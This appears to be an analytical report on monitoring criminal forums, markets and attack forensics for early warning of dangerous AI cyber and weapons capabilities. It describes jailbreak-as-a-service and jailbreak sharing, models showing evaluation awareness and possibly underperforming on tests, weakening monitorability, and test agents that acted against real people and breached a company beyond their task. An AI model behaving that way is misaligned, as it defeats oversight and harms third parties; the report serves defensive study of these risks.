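# Monitoring the Criminal Underground for Early Warning of Dangerous AI Capabilities

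## Capability thresholds, lab evaluations and threat intelligence

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They largely base how tightly they guard a model on the results. Evidence from outside the laboratory could help check those tests. It includes the AI tools and advice that criminals trade on the forums, markets and chat channels of the underground ecosystem, the logs and malware that attacks leave behind, AI companies' records of how customers use their models, and victims' reports of losses to police and hotlines. Security firms and governments have long collected and analysed evidence about attackers, their tools and their plans, a practice known as threat intelligence. Whether it can also give early warning of a dangerous AI model depends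 on what the warning should be about, which AI companies have defined fairly clearly in their safety frameworks.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the stated policy of an AI lab or a government requires stronger safeguards for a model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced such thresholds in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version paired each threshold with protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

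OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a current example of capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw that is unknown to the software's maker and has no fix yet. According to SecurityWeek, a model also qualifies as Critical if it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

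Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. In early August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the upcoming model had critical cyber abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI ran further tests and concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model did meet the threshold. The definition of Critical may change, because OpenAI announced between those two dates that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

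Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns known types of weapon. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These definitions come from version 3.4, in force since July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as the latest on December 2.

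At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve existing protections, including classifiers (programs that screen out dangerous requests) and exemptions for trusted users. It also relies on paid and in-house attempts to break the safeguards, and on threat intelligence about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At the higher threshold, it would extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats early.

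Both companies define their thresholds by what people, or the model alone, could do in the real world. A laboratory can test this only indirectly. It can let a model attack a copy of a computer network, but it cannot give graduates a pathogen to test what they would do with it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

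### How lab evaluations work, and how they mislead

A lab evaluation is a controlled test of what a model can do, run by its developer or an outside tester. In cybersecurity, testers began with multiple-choice questions, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. Later they added cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. Successive models' scores on the same test show how fast an ability is growing and roughly how near it is to the threshold.

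SecurityWeek reported that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. In a separate evaluation built around more recently disclosed flaws, it found two zero-days on its own. These are closer to the Critical definition than the perfect score is, because nobody had pointed the flaws out to the model. But the definition refers to "many hardened systems" and Astra found only two flaws, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise.

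A perfect score also means that ExploitBench can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger successor, a problem evaluators call saturation. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Attack Surface AI, describes the same problem in cyber ranges. The best models could complete every step of two ranges on some attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had by then turned to a third, unreleased range that no current model could solve. Test developers struggle to build harder tests quickly enough. A saturated test shows little beyond the minimum a model can do, which helps to explain why a company may say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability before it can say anything firmer.

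Other faults make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. Real networks are messier than simulated ones and have defenders who notice an intruder and respond. A model that succeeds against an undefended simulated network may fail against a bank. Testers can close some of this gap by making the tests more lifelike, but this can also make them riskier. AISI gave AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, internet access during a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened internet access before resuming most of its testing. The new controls make an accident less likely, but they also make the tests less like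 a real attack in this respect.

Testers may also get less out of a model than a determined attacker would, a failure known as under-elicitation. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the institute's finding that a key factor in what the best systems can do is still the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in stages. A criminal group with a better scaffold or more patience than the lab could therefore get performance from a model that the lab never saw. Labs do underestimate their models. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, by its chief scientist's account,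 the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave differently or perform worse on purpose. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one AISI test before release. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

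The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the question. It does not show that the model hid anything, and a suspicious model may well try its hardest. But testers have fewer ways to find out whether a model is holding back. One way is to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties behind monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system, are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment of misaligned models, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger hidden abilities.

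Timing is a further difficulty, because until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. The AI testing organisation Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

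Real-world evidence is most useful for catching test errors that make a model look too safe. If criminals use a model to do something that seemed beyond it in its developer's tests, the tests were wrong, whether because the scaffold was poor or because the model held back. Real-world evidence is less useful for showing that tests exaggerated the danger, because a lack of attacks has several other possible explanations.

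### Ability, access, use and harm

Public discussion of dangerous AI tends to conflate four claims that each need their own evidence: that a model has an ability, that attackers can get the model, that attackers use it, and that their use increases harm.

Lab evaluations measure a model's ability but reveal little about who can access it, which depends on what the developer does with the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, while security professionals who pass its vetting can apply for three tiers of less restricted access. Two customers of the same company can therefore get very different amounts of help with an attack. Developers can also delay access to a model without changing its ability. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address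 security*, reported in November that Anthropic was holding back a new model because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough.

Restrictions like these cannot be enforced on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, a test result on a closed model gives about half a year's notice before criminals can download a comparable one. This is only a projection from test results, and it covers only access to the models.

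Attackers who can get a capable model may still ignore it. Many crimes work well enough with old methods, so a profitable gang has little reason to change. To show that attackers have used a model, an investigator needs evidence such as a provider's record of their requests or malware that contacts a model while it runs. Forum advertisements are weaker evidence. They show that somebody hopes to sell a tool, and perhaps that criminals can get it, but not that anyone has used it in an attack.

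Harm is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires measuring uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with an AI model than without it. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages in half the time but does not use the time saved to commit more fraud, there is no uplift. Rising losses do not prove uplift either, since they may come from more victims going online or from better reporting. Investigators have to connect the losses to AI use and then estimate how much harm the same criminals would have done without it.

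Confusing these claims can lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate what models can do. Large numbers of AI-written scam messages demonstrate use, and possibly harm, but don't show whether any model can find zero-days in hardened systems. If investigators find no AI-built zero-day attacks, models may still be capable of them, since attackers may lack access to that capability, may not need it, or may have hidden its use.

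### Six sources of visibility

For cyberattacks, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources from which defenders can learn what AI can do and how attackers use it. One is penetration testing, or pen-testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Another involves APIs. An API lets customers' software send requests to a model that a company hosts, and the company has a log of those requests. The table gives the essay's judgment of each source. The last column, which matches the sources to the four claims, is this report's addition.

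| Source | How informative | How likely to last | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab evaluations of cyber ability | Clear numbers that allow comparison over time, but a gap between test and real attack | Uncertain: tests saturate quickly, though new designs may keep pace | Ability |
| Flaw-finding and pen-testing by defenders | Real systems, but different tools from attackers' and often no active defence; commercial interests shape what companies publish | The work will continue; publication is less certain | Ability |
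| Open-source AI pen-testing tools | Anyone can study them; they show the least that attackers have | Uncertain: makers may withhold or sell tools, and models may write their own | Ability, access |
| Monitoring of the underground ecosystem | Shows demand, prices and the spread of tools; much poor information, and few sophisticated attackers | At risk if criminals move to private channels | Access, some use |
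| Forensic work after incidents | Can reveal new uses of AI and how common they are, but AI's part is hard to prove | At risk as attackers and models leave fewer traces | Use, some harm |
| Providers' API logs | The clearest and most detailed view of use, but blind to models that attackers run themselves | At risk if attackers leave hosted models | Use |

The essay is fairly optimistic that observers can keep a rough overview of what AI systems can do, but much less optimistic that they can know how attackers, especially the most sophisticated ones, use them. It also notes that more realistic sources tend to give less clear measurements. A test score is exact but comes from an artificial setting, while investigators of a real intrusion may never learn whether the intruder had help from a model.

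The ranking is one writer's qualitative judgment and includes no measurements of how fast any source is fading. It covers only cyberattacks and omits police, complaint and hotline records, which come closest to measuring harm. Even so, it suggests a problem for a second alarm, because the sources that could contradict the labs are at risk, and those most likely to survive repeat the kind of information labs already have.

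### From collection to warning

These sources provide a warning only after threat intelligence analysts have worked through them. The work runs in a cycle that usually begins with a question from someone who has a decision to make. They might ask whether people without programming skills can now buy a working exploit within a day of a flaw becoming public. Analysts then collect material that could answer the question, such as forum posts, malware samples and logs from a victim's network. Most of it is unusable until they translate it, remove duplicates, work out which aliases belong to the same seller and discard obvious frauds. They compare what remains across sources and weigh rival explanations. A seller's boast, for example, becomes much more credible if the advertised tool turns up in an attack. The Attack Surface AI essay notes that Google's threat intelligence group makes this kind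 of comparison between the logs of Google's Gemini models and evidence from real incidents, including malware. Once they have reached a conclusion, analysts tell the person who asked what they think is happening, how confident they are and what would change their minds. That person might be an official who can require tighter controls on a model found to have given attackers substantial help, or someone on the safety team at the company that made it. The response, and whatever the analysts turn out to have got wrong, shapes the next question. Each stage uses up some of the time between the first sign of a new ability and the harm it could do.

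## What criminals say and sell on underground forums

Underground forums are among the easiest places to observe criminals discussing AI. Members ask for help, advertise tools, complain about sellers and argue about the news, and many threads stay online for years. The posts mainly show what criminals can access, and to a lesser extent what they use. Security researchers also value forums because members sometimes discuss new flaws and attacks before they become widely known. Turning posts into evidence takes several steps, and each can lose or distort information.

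### From forum posts to evidence

Some underground forums let anyone join, others require an anonymity network such as Tor, and the most exclusive admit members only by invitation or after vetting. An analyst who wants to stay in a vetted forum has to post regularly under a believable false identity. Any large collection of forum posts therefore probably includes an unknown number written by analysts posing as criminals.

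Once inside, researchers run scrapers, programs that copy pages automatically. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has used them to build CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years, which academics can use under a licence. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used CrimeBB to study forums that anyone can join. Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company, also covers invitation-only forums. In November 2025 it gathered about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, along with more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 channels on the messaging app Telegram. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, worked with Flare, where Paquette is employed, because they thought even the best-funded university could not maintain such a system.

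Researchers then have to find the threads about AI. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", which gave them 808,526 threads up to December 10, 2025. They dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and had 97,895 left. This removed almost nine in ten matches, presumably in part because words like "model" and "prompt" have so many other uses. Dupont and colleagues instead asked Flare's AI search tool, "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" Flare can also translate posts from Russian, Chinese, Arabic and other languages. Criminal slang can confuse such tools, so researchers may miss relevant threads without knowing it.

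Sorting the results is harder than finding them. Hughes and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups threads with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics, and they selected 11 about AI. When they checked six boards devoted to AI on one forum, they found that the program had not placed 43.7% of the threads in any topic. It needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it is likely to leave out the first few discussions of a new technique, which may matter most for early warning.

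They also used a language model running on their own computers to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80% of the 2,603 threads it selected were relevant, but it put almost every one in the wrong category. The selection also gave a misleading picture of the forums because it favoured long discussions of AI coding, which the researchers had asked for, and missed more common uses of AI that turned up in random samples. Two people read 3,203 threads from all the samples, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

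No team can read everything this way, so better automation would help. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, August 2026) describes DarkBot, a system of eleven AI agents that joins forum discussions and asks members questions. One agent reads a text and lists the attack techniques in it, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of more than 200 techniques grouped under 14 broader aims. The researchers tested this agent on 105 threat reports labelled by experts. It found 46.4% of the techniques, and 19% of those it listed were correct. An older program, LADDER, found 15.8%, with about the same share of errors. DarkBot's agent found 74.4% of the broader aims, and about half of those it listed were correct.

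Those tests used reports written by security professionals, which are generally more explicit than forum posts. On 100 CrimeBB threads, the agent listed 1,996 techniques and LADDER listed 50, but there were no expert labels to show how many were right. The team did not trust the agent's output enough to use it for scoring, and had a person check every technique against the text. An automatic tally of attack techniques on forums could therefore consist mostly of errors. Systems like this are more useful for choosing what a human should read. Dupont and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found Flare's system was about 96% accurate on average, but a result for one system and task does not establish accuracy for other systems or tasks.

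DarkBot's best-known figure comes from a simulation, in which it recovered 72.8% of the techniques in 100 CrimeBB conversations, starting from only the first post of each. DarkBot put its questions to a language model that held the complete conversation and returned a member's original reply whenever DarkBot asked directly about it. The first posts alone contained 32.3% of the techniques. The test shows that DarkBot asks relevant questions, but not that criminals would answer them.

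Bossi and colleagues also tested DarkBot on two real forums, BlackHatWorld and Dread. They posted 20 pairs of identical opening messages and let DarkBot join one thread in each pair. Over seven days, the threads it joined produced an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat information, such as technical traces of attacks, than the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 7.38, so the true gain could be very small. In threads started by forum members, DarkBot received replies in 22 of 33 on BlackHatWorld but only 16 of 57 on Dread, where the conversations were generally more relevant to security. One member told DarkBot that they had built and tested EDR-Freeze, which evades security software and had become public only a month earlier. Such details are valuable, but bots that keep conversations going also add to the activity that other researchers measure.

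### Curiosity and doubt in early 2025

Dupont and colleagues used Flare's archive to study how criminals were adopting AI between January and July 2025. Their search returned 12,707 threads. They reviewed a summary of each and kept 163 conversations, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. About 30% of the conversations came from XSS, one of the elite forums.

Three exclusions account for most of the reduction. The researchers left out discussions of AI-generated pornography and intimate images made without consent. These came mainly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. They removed threads about using AI to make money from cryptocurrency, because these looked more like attempts to cheat other criminals than real innovations. They also dropped lists of free AI tools, some with as many as 500 entries, that included no discussion of whether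 the tools were useful for crime. The first exclusion matters most for interpreting the results, because it removed a use of AI that was already causing well-documented harm. The study therefore cannot show that criminal use of AI in general was immature in 2025.

The researchers interpreted the conversations using the diffusion of innovations, a theory the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s. According to Rogers, people learn about an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and then confirm or reverse their decision. They are more likely to adopt an innovation that has clear advantages, fits their habits, and is easy to understand, try out and see others use. Rogers also grouped people by how early they adopt. The first 2.5% are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters, followed by an early majority, a late majority and laggards.

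Misuse of ordinary AI products was the most common theme, making up about a quarter of everything the researchers coded. Members discussed ChatGPT in 32 of the 61 threads about legal tools, the Chinese model DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Many thought that the commercial models were better but too restricted, while models they could run themselves were more private and refused fewer requests but were slower and less capable. Members therefore put a lot of effort into jailbreaks. They shared ready-made prompts and academic papers, and compared how easy different models were to jailbreak.

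Forum users were more hopeful about using AI for fraud than for hacking. Some described chatbots that could rehearse a scam with them or suggest arguments to staff in a fraudulent call centre during calls. Others wanted to vary the wording of spam so that filters would not recognise it. Interest was strong enough that members of Exploit, another elite forum, asked for a section on AI in March 2025 and got one.

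Concerns about AI accounted for 17.6% of the material, and half of that was scepticism about whether it worked. Experienced members complained that models made up functions that didn't exist and wrote poor code, and said that good malware still required expertise. Some worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would report them to the police, or that criminal AI tools contained hidden code to steal from their users. Others complained about AI-written posts on the forums. One malware developer dismissed AI's work as derivative but admitted he might just be protecting his job.

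Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that only a small group of innovators had real expertise. They rated about 40% of the conversations as technically basic and 32% as expert. But Rogers's categories, such as "innovators", are shares of a population, and a selection of threads cannot show what share of criminals had adopted AI. Forum members may also keep their most valuable methods to themselves. The study is therefore better evidence of what criminals were willing to discuss, and of the obstacles they met, than of how many used AI successfully. The researchers suggest that live monitoring of promising posts could provide early warning.

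### Two scenarios for AI and cybercrime

Hughes and colleagues studied a longer period and far more material. They first published their study in March 2026 with data up to December 2025, and later extended the data to July 10, 2026. They describe two hypothetical scenarios to mark the limits of how AI might affect cybercrime.

The "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science fiction series, is the more extreme scenario. AI agents would do much of the work that now requires a criminal group, and sellers would offer them as a gang in a box. One person could then run an operation that today needs specialists in breaking in, managing infected computers and collecting the money. Criminals would still have to fix the tools when they broke and keep adapting to defences. They would also compete harder for limited resources such as infected machines and customers.

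"Vibercrime" is named after vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and lets AI write it. In this scenario, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, beginners produce a glut of unreliable tools that they don't understand, and the main criminal businesses carry on much as before.

Hughes and colleagues found elements of both, but little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. In data up to the end of 2025, they saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find new software flaws or meaningfully improve the harmful part of malware. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already buy or copy working scripts. Those who did benefit mostly knew how to program, and used AI for routine tasks they would previously have solved by searching the web. Many of their success stories came from legal jobs or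 hobbies.

AI made more difference where criminals already relied on automation. Forum members used it to fill websites with text and push them up search rankings for advertising money, to make social media bots seem more human, and to produce messages and images for romance scams. Even these schemes usually required a lot of manual work and brought in little money. Some romance scammers complained that chatbots were taking their victims, who could now get companionship from AI.

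The researchers also found that, by the end of 2025, forums had no market in guides, tools or services for AI agents that could run servers or manage networks of infected computers. Forums normally develop such a market around any method that works, so the researchers argue that some of this trade should have appeared if these agents were transforming cybercrime. The argument is reasonable for methods that spread through open forums, but weaker for a small group that has no need to sell its methods. The researchers acknowledge that they can learn little from their data about closed groups and larger criminal organisations.

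From January 2026, forum members used Claude for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did. They still used it mainly for ordinary software, and beginners continued to struggle. Jailbreaks became more elaborate as AI companies strengthened their safeguards. Some members finished projects built with AI, then complained that they could not make money from them.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. A language model had picked out 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read for the update, and they had found that this method favoured discussions of AI coding. A separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose quickly in early 2026, which makes the shift more believable. Hughes and colleagues say they are confident that there was no evidence of major structural disruption to hacking up to mid-2026. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with some AI companies'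 reports of misuse. Their data end about two months before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

The two studies support each other to some extent. They used different collections, and Flare's data included elite forums that were missing from the Cambridge sample. Both found more interest in ordinary AI products than in specialised criminal ones, and more promise for AI in fraud than in malware.

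### The market for criminal AI tools

At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho surveyed the criminal AI market for the security company Trend Micro. Their report, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found little sign that criminals had built their own models, despite product names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. The main business was what they call jailbreak-as-a-service, in which the seller's chatbot forwards a customer's request to a commercial model with instructions designed to get around its restrictions. The makers of one such tool, Xanthorox, claimed to run their own uncensored model on local machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong evidence that it was using one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google.

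WormGPT is now mostly a brand name. Its creator closed the original service in August 2023, and Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that newer versions shared none of its code. Many just pass requests to models such as Grok or Mixtral. A version called WormGPT 4 went on sale in September 2025, but CyberScoop reported the model behind it was unknown.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) presents the market as more serious and reports that it matured during 2025. Sellers on English- and Russian-language forums offered tools for several stages of an attack. They advertised almost every notable tool for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Other advertised uses included writing malware, researching targets and making fake images to pass identity checks. Some sellers also advertised help with exploiting software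 flaws, which Google describes as finding published research or existing flaws. This is well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns zero-days.

By 2026, much of the trade was in access to ordinary models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes sellers offering discounted subscriptions, API keys and accounts meant for vetted security professionals. The vetted accounts allow cyber work that the public versions block, as with Anthropic's verification programme. One forum member claimed to have paid $500 for such an account, and a seller advertised them for $140 and later for up to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims, but even if they are exaggerated, the interest shows that some criminals regard the limits on public models as an obstacle.

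Others avoid AI companies altogether. ReliaQuest found a growing preference for uncensored open-weight models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones but more predictable and private. Buyers who want something more specialised can hire people to build AI call centres or face-swapping software. These are examples of advertised prices from 2025 and 2026:

| Offer | Advertised price | Reported by |
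|---|---|---|
| Google account with an AI subscription that normally costs $250 a month | $80 | Dupont and colleagues |
| WormGPT copy | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| WormGPT 4, lifetime access | From $220 | CyberScoop |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Account meant for vetted security professionals | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| Face-swapping software | $800 | ReliaQuest |
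| Custom AI system | $1,500 to over $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices and do not show how many people bought anything. Rapid7 warns that prices in this market change quickly because of fraud, rebranding and police action.

None of these surveys measures what share of the market is resold access or fraud, but together they suggest that most branded chatbots rely on models that somebody else built. Whether this amounts to fraud depends on what the seller promised. A working jailbreak may be worth paying for, even if the seller lies about having trained a model. Other offers give the buyer nothing, and Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams during 2026, many involving fake access to Claude. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived scams, but accepts that some provide uncensored answers. An earlier Sophos investigation of four forums and marketplaces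 found members accusing sellers of criminal chatbots of fraud.

Even honest sellers have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum member advertising an update that connected Claude to Cobalt Strike, a long-established tool for controlling computers after a break-in. The update may save users time, but Sophos saw little new in it as a method of attack. Sophos had not tested the claims made for this or the other AI tools it described. It also saw more advertisements in 2026 seeking people who could use AI on behalf of others. These advertisements suggest growing demand for AI skills, but they could also mean that many criminals cannot get the tools to work by themselves.

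### Why counts of AI discussions say little

Threat intelligence companies often summarise criminal interest in AI with a single large number. In March 2026, Flashpoint (2026) reported that illicit discussions of AI had risen 1,500% in one month, from 362,000 mentions in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December. The company presented this as a sign that criminals were moving rapidly from experiments to working systems. Flashpoint's midyear *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of the year.

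The counts do not change as a measure of ability would. Enterprise Security Tech reported that Flashpoint had counted over 2.5 million AI-related posts between January and May 2025, or about 500,000 a month. The November figure was lower, and the 22 million posts in early 2026 average about 3.7 million a month, well below the December peak. If mentions tracked ability, criminals would have become less capable during 2025, far more capable in December, and then lost much of that gain. The figures are also variously described as mentions, posts and discussions, so they may not count the same thing.

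Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* reports that Flashpoint counted over 1.5 billion discussions in 2025, with a peak of roughly 6 million in December. These figures cannot both be right as published, because twelve months at that peak would total only 72 million.

A count can rise without any change in what criminals can do. Flashpoint itself notes heavy spamming on the channels where sellers advertise AI tools, so one advertisement may appear many times. The channels include Reddit and GitHub, which millions of people use for ordinary purposes. News also produces more posts. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Sophos saw established forum members debating what it meant. They did not have the model, but their posts would still count as criminal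 discussion of AI.

The forum studies show that researchers may discard most of the material they collect once they read it. Dupont and colleagues kept 163 of 12,707 threads, or about 1.3%, even though they had searched specifically for malicious uses. A raw count would have included the threads they discarded. Some of these described real abuse that they had chosen not to study, but others were apparent attempts to cheat other criminals or long lists of free AI tools.

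People who repeat large counts of posts can also misreport them as evidence of damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. The monitor's AI-generated entry on Flashpoint's findings, *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), described the 1,500% rise in discussions as a 1,500% surge in AI-enabled cybercrime that had caused significant harm. The OECD notes that entries do not represent its official views.

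A falling count can also mislead. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of using AI to write web articles peaked early and then declined steadily. They think the decline may reflect successful adoption, because members who had been sharing methods and comparing results had less to discuss once the methods worked.

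## Evidence of AI use found in attacks

Attacks leave evidence of how criminals used AI, often including details they would not willingly share in forum posts. Security firms that respond to an attack collect logs, malware samples and other technical traces, known together as incident telemetry. Some of these traces can show that a criminal used AI, but few identify a model. Investigators usually have to infer AI involvement from indirect clues, most of which could have other explanations.

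### Clues and their other explanations

This table ranks the main kinds of clue, from strongest to weakest, by how hard they are to explain without a criminal using AI.

| Clue | What it can show | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and session logs from the attacker's own machine | What the person asked for and what the model did | The owner may be an authorised tester or a researcher who reports flaws for a reward |
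| Calls to a model during an attack | Software involved in the attack contacted a model | Employees and ordinary programs on the same network also contact models |
| A prompt inside malware | The author meant the program to use a model | It may be a researcher's demonstration or an experiment that never worked |
| Code style | A model probably wrote some of the code | The author may have copied AI-written code, or may simply write tidily |
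| Operating speed | Software carried out the attack | Ordinary scripts are fast too |

Code style is among the weaker signs of AI use because it is easy to copy and to remove. Language models tend to write tidy code with a comment explaining almost every step, but so do people who write tutorials. A criminal who copies a script from a public site may also copy comments that a model wrote. An attacker who wants to hide AI use can delete the comments, so their absence is not evidence that a person wrote the code.

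Speed measured in seconds is even weaker evidence of AI use. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) timed AI agents in a test attack and found that they typically replied within 1.7 seconds, but most of the ordinary bots that attacked the researchers' decoy servers were just as quick. Speed over a whole intrusion is stronger evidence, because the attacker has to react to an unfamiliar network, which simple scripts do badly.

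Investigators can be more confident that an attacker used AI when they have several clues. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which an intruder did in under 10 hours what the team estimates would take human operators about two weeks. The team also found calls to several models in parallel, structured text files that passed information between agents, and scripts that looked AI-generated. During ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier models. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, and the two weeks are only an estimate, so neither the claim nor the speed would be convincing without the model calls.

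The intruder also used stolen keys to run AI agents on the victim's cloud AI service. Running agents there can leave a record with the victim, though Unit 42 warns that it also hides the attacker's requests among the company's normal ones. The attack needed no zero-day, and a person still set the goals and made the important decisions. The case is good evidence that AI can speed up a skilled attacker, but not that a model could have carried out the whole attack alone.

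### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

The best-known estimate of AI use in attacks comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's Sloan business school and the company Safe Security. It attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 to AI-enabled groups. The paper labelled eight gangs as users of AI and counted all of their attacks, 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded, without relying on traces from individual attacks. By this method, if a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks count as AI-enabled.

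The result depends on very few labels. LockBit accounts for 815 attacks, and without it the share falls to 52%. For LockBit and three other gangs, the paper cites general advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cites a web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about a later year than the study covers. The paper also calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, although both were worms from 2017 that spread by following fixed instructions.

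Summaries turned a finding about which gangs had some connection to AI into a stronger claim about how those gangs carried out their attacks. The paper's opening pages state that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) describes 80% of attacks as "now powered by AI".

MIT Sloan removed the paper after security researchers objected, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Kevin Beaumont, one of the most prominent critics, pointed out that firms that respond to attacks still find the usual ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". This goes further than his evidence, because the way an intruder got in does not show what software helped them. For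 example, the intruder in Unit 42's case used AI agents throughout but also relied on familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in code. Nobody has measured the real share for 2023 and 2024, though it may well be small.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a Python script that got past two-factor authentication, the extra login check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

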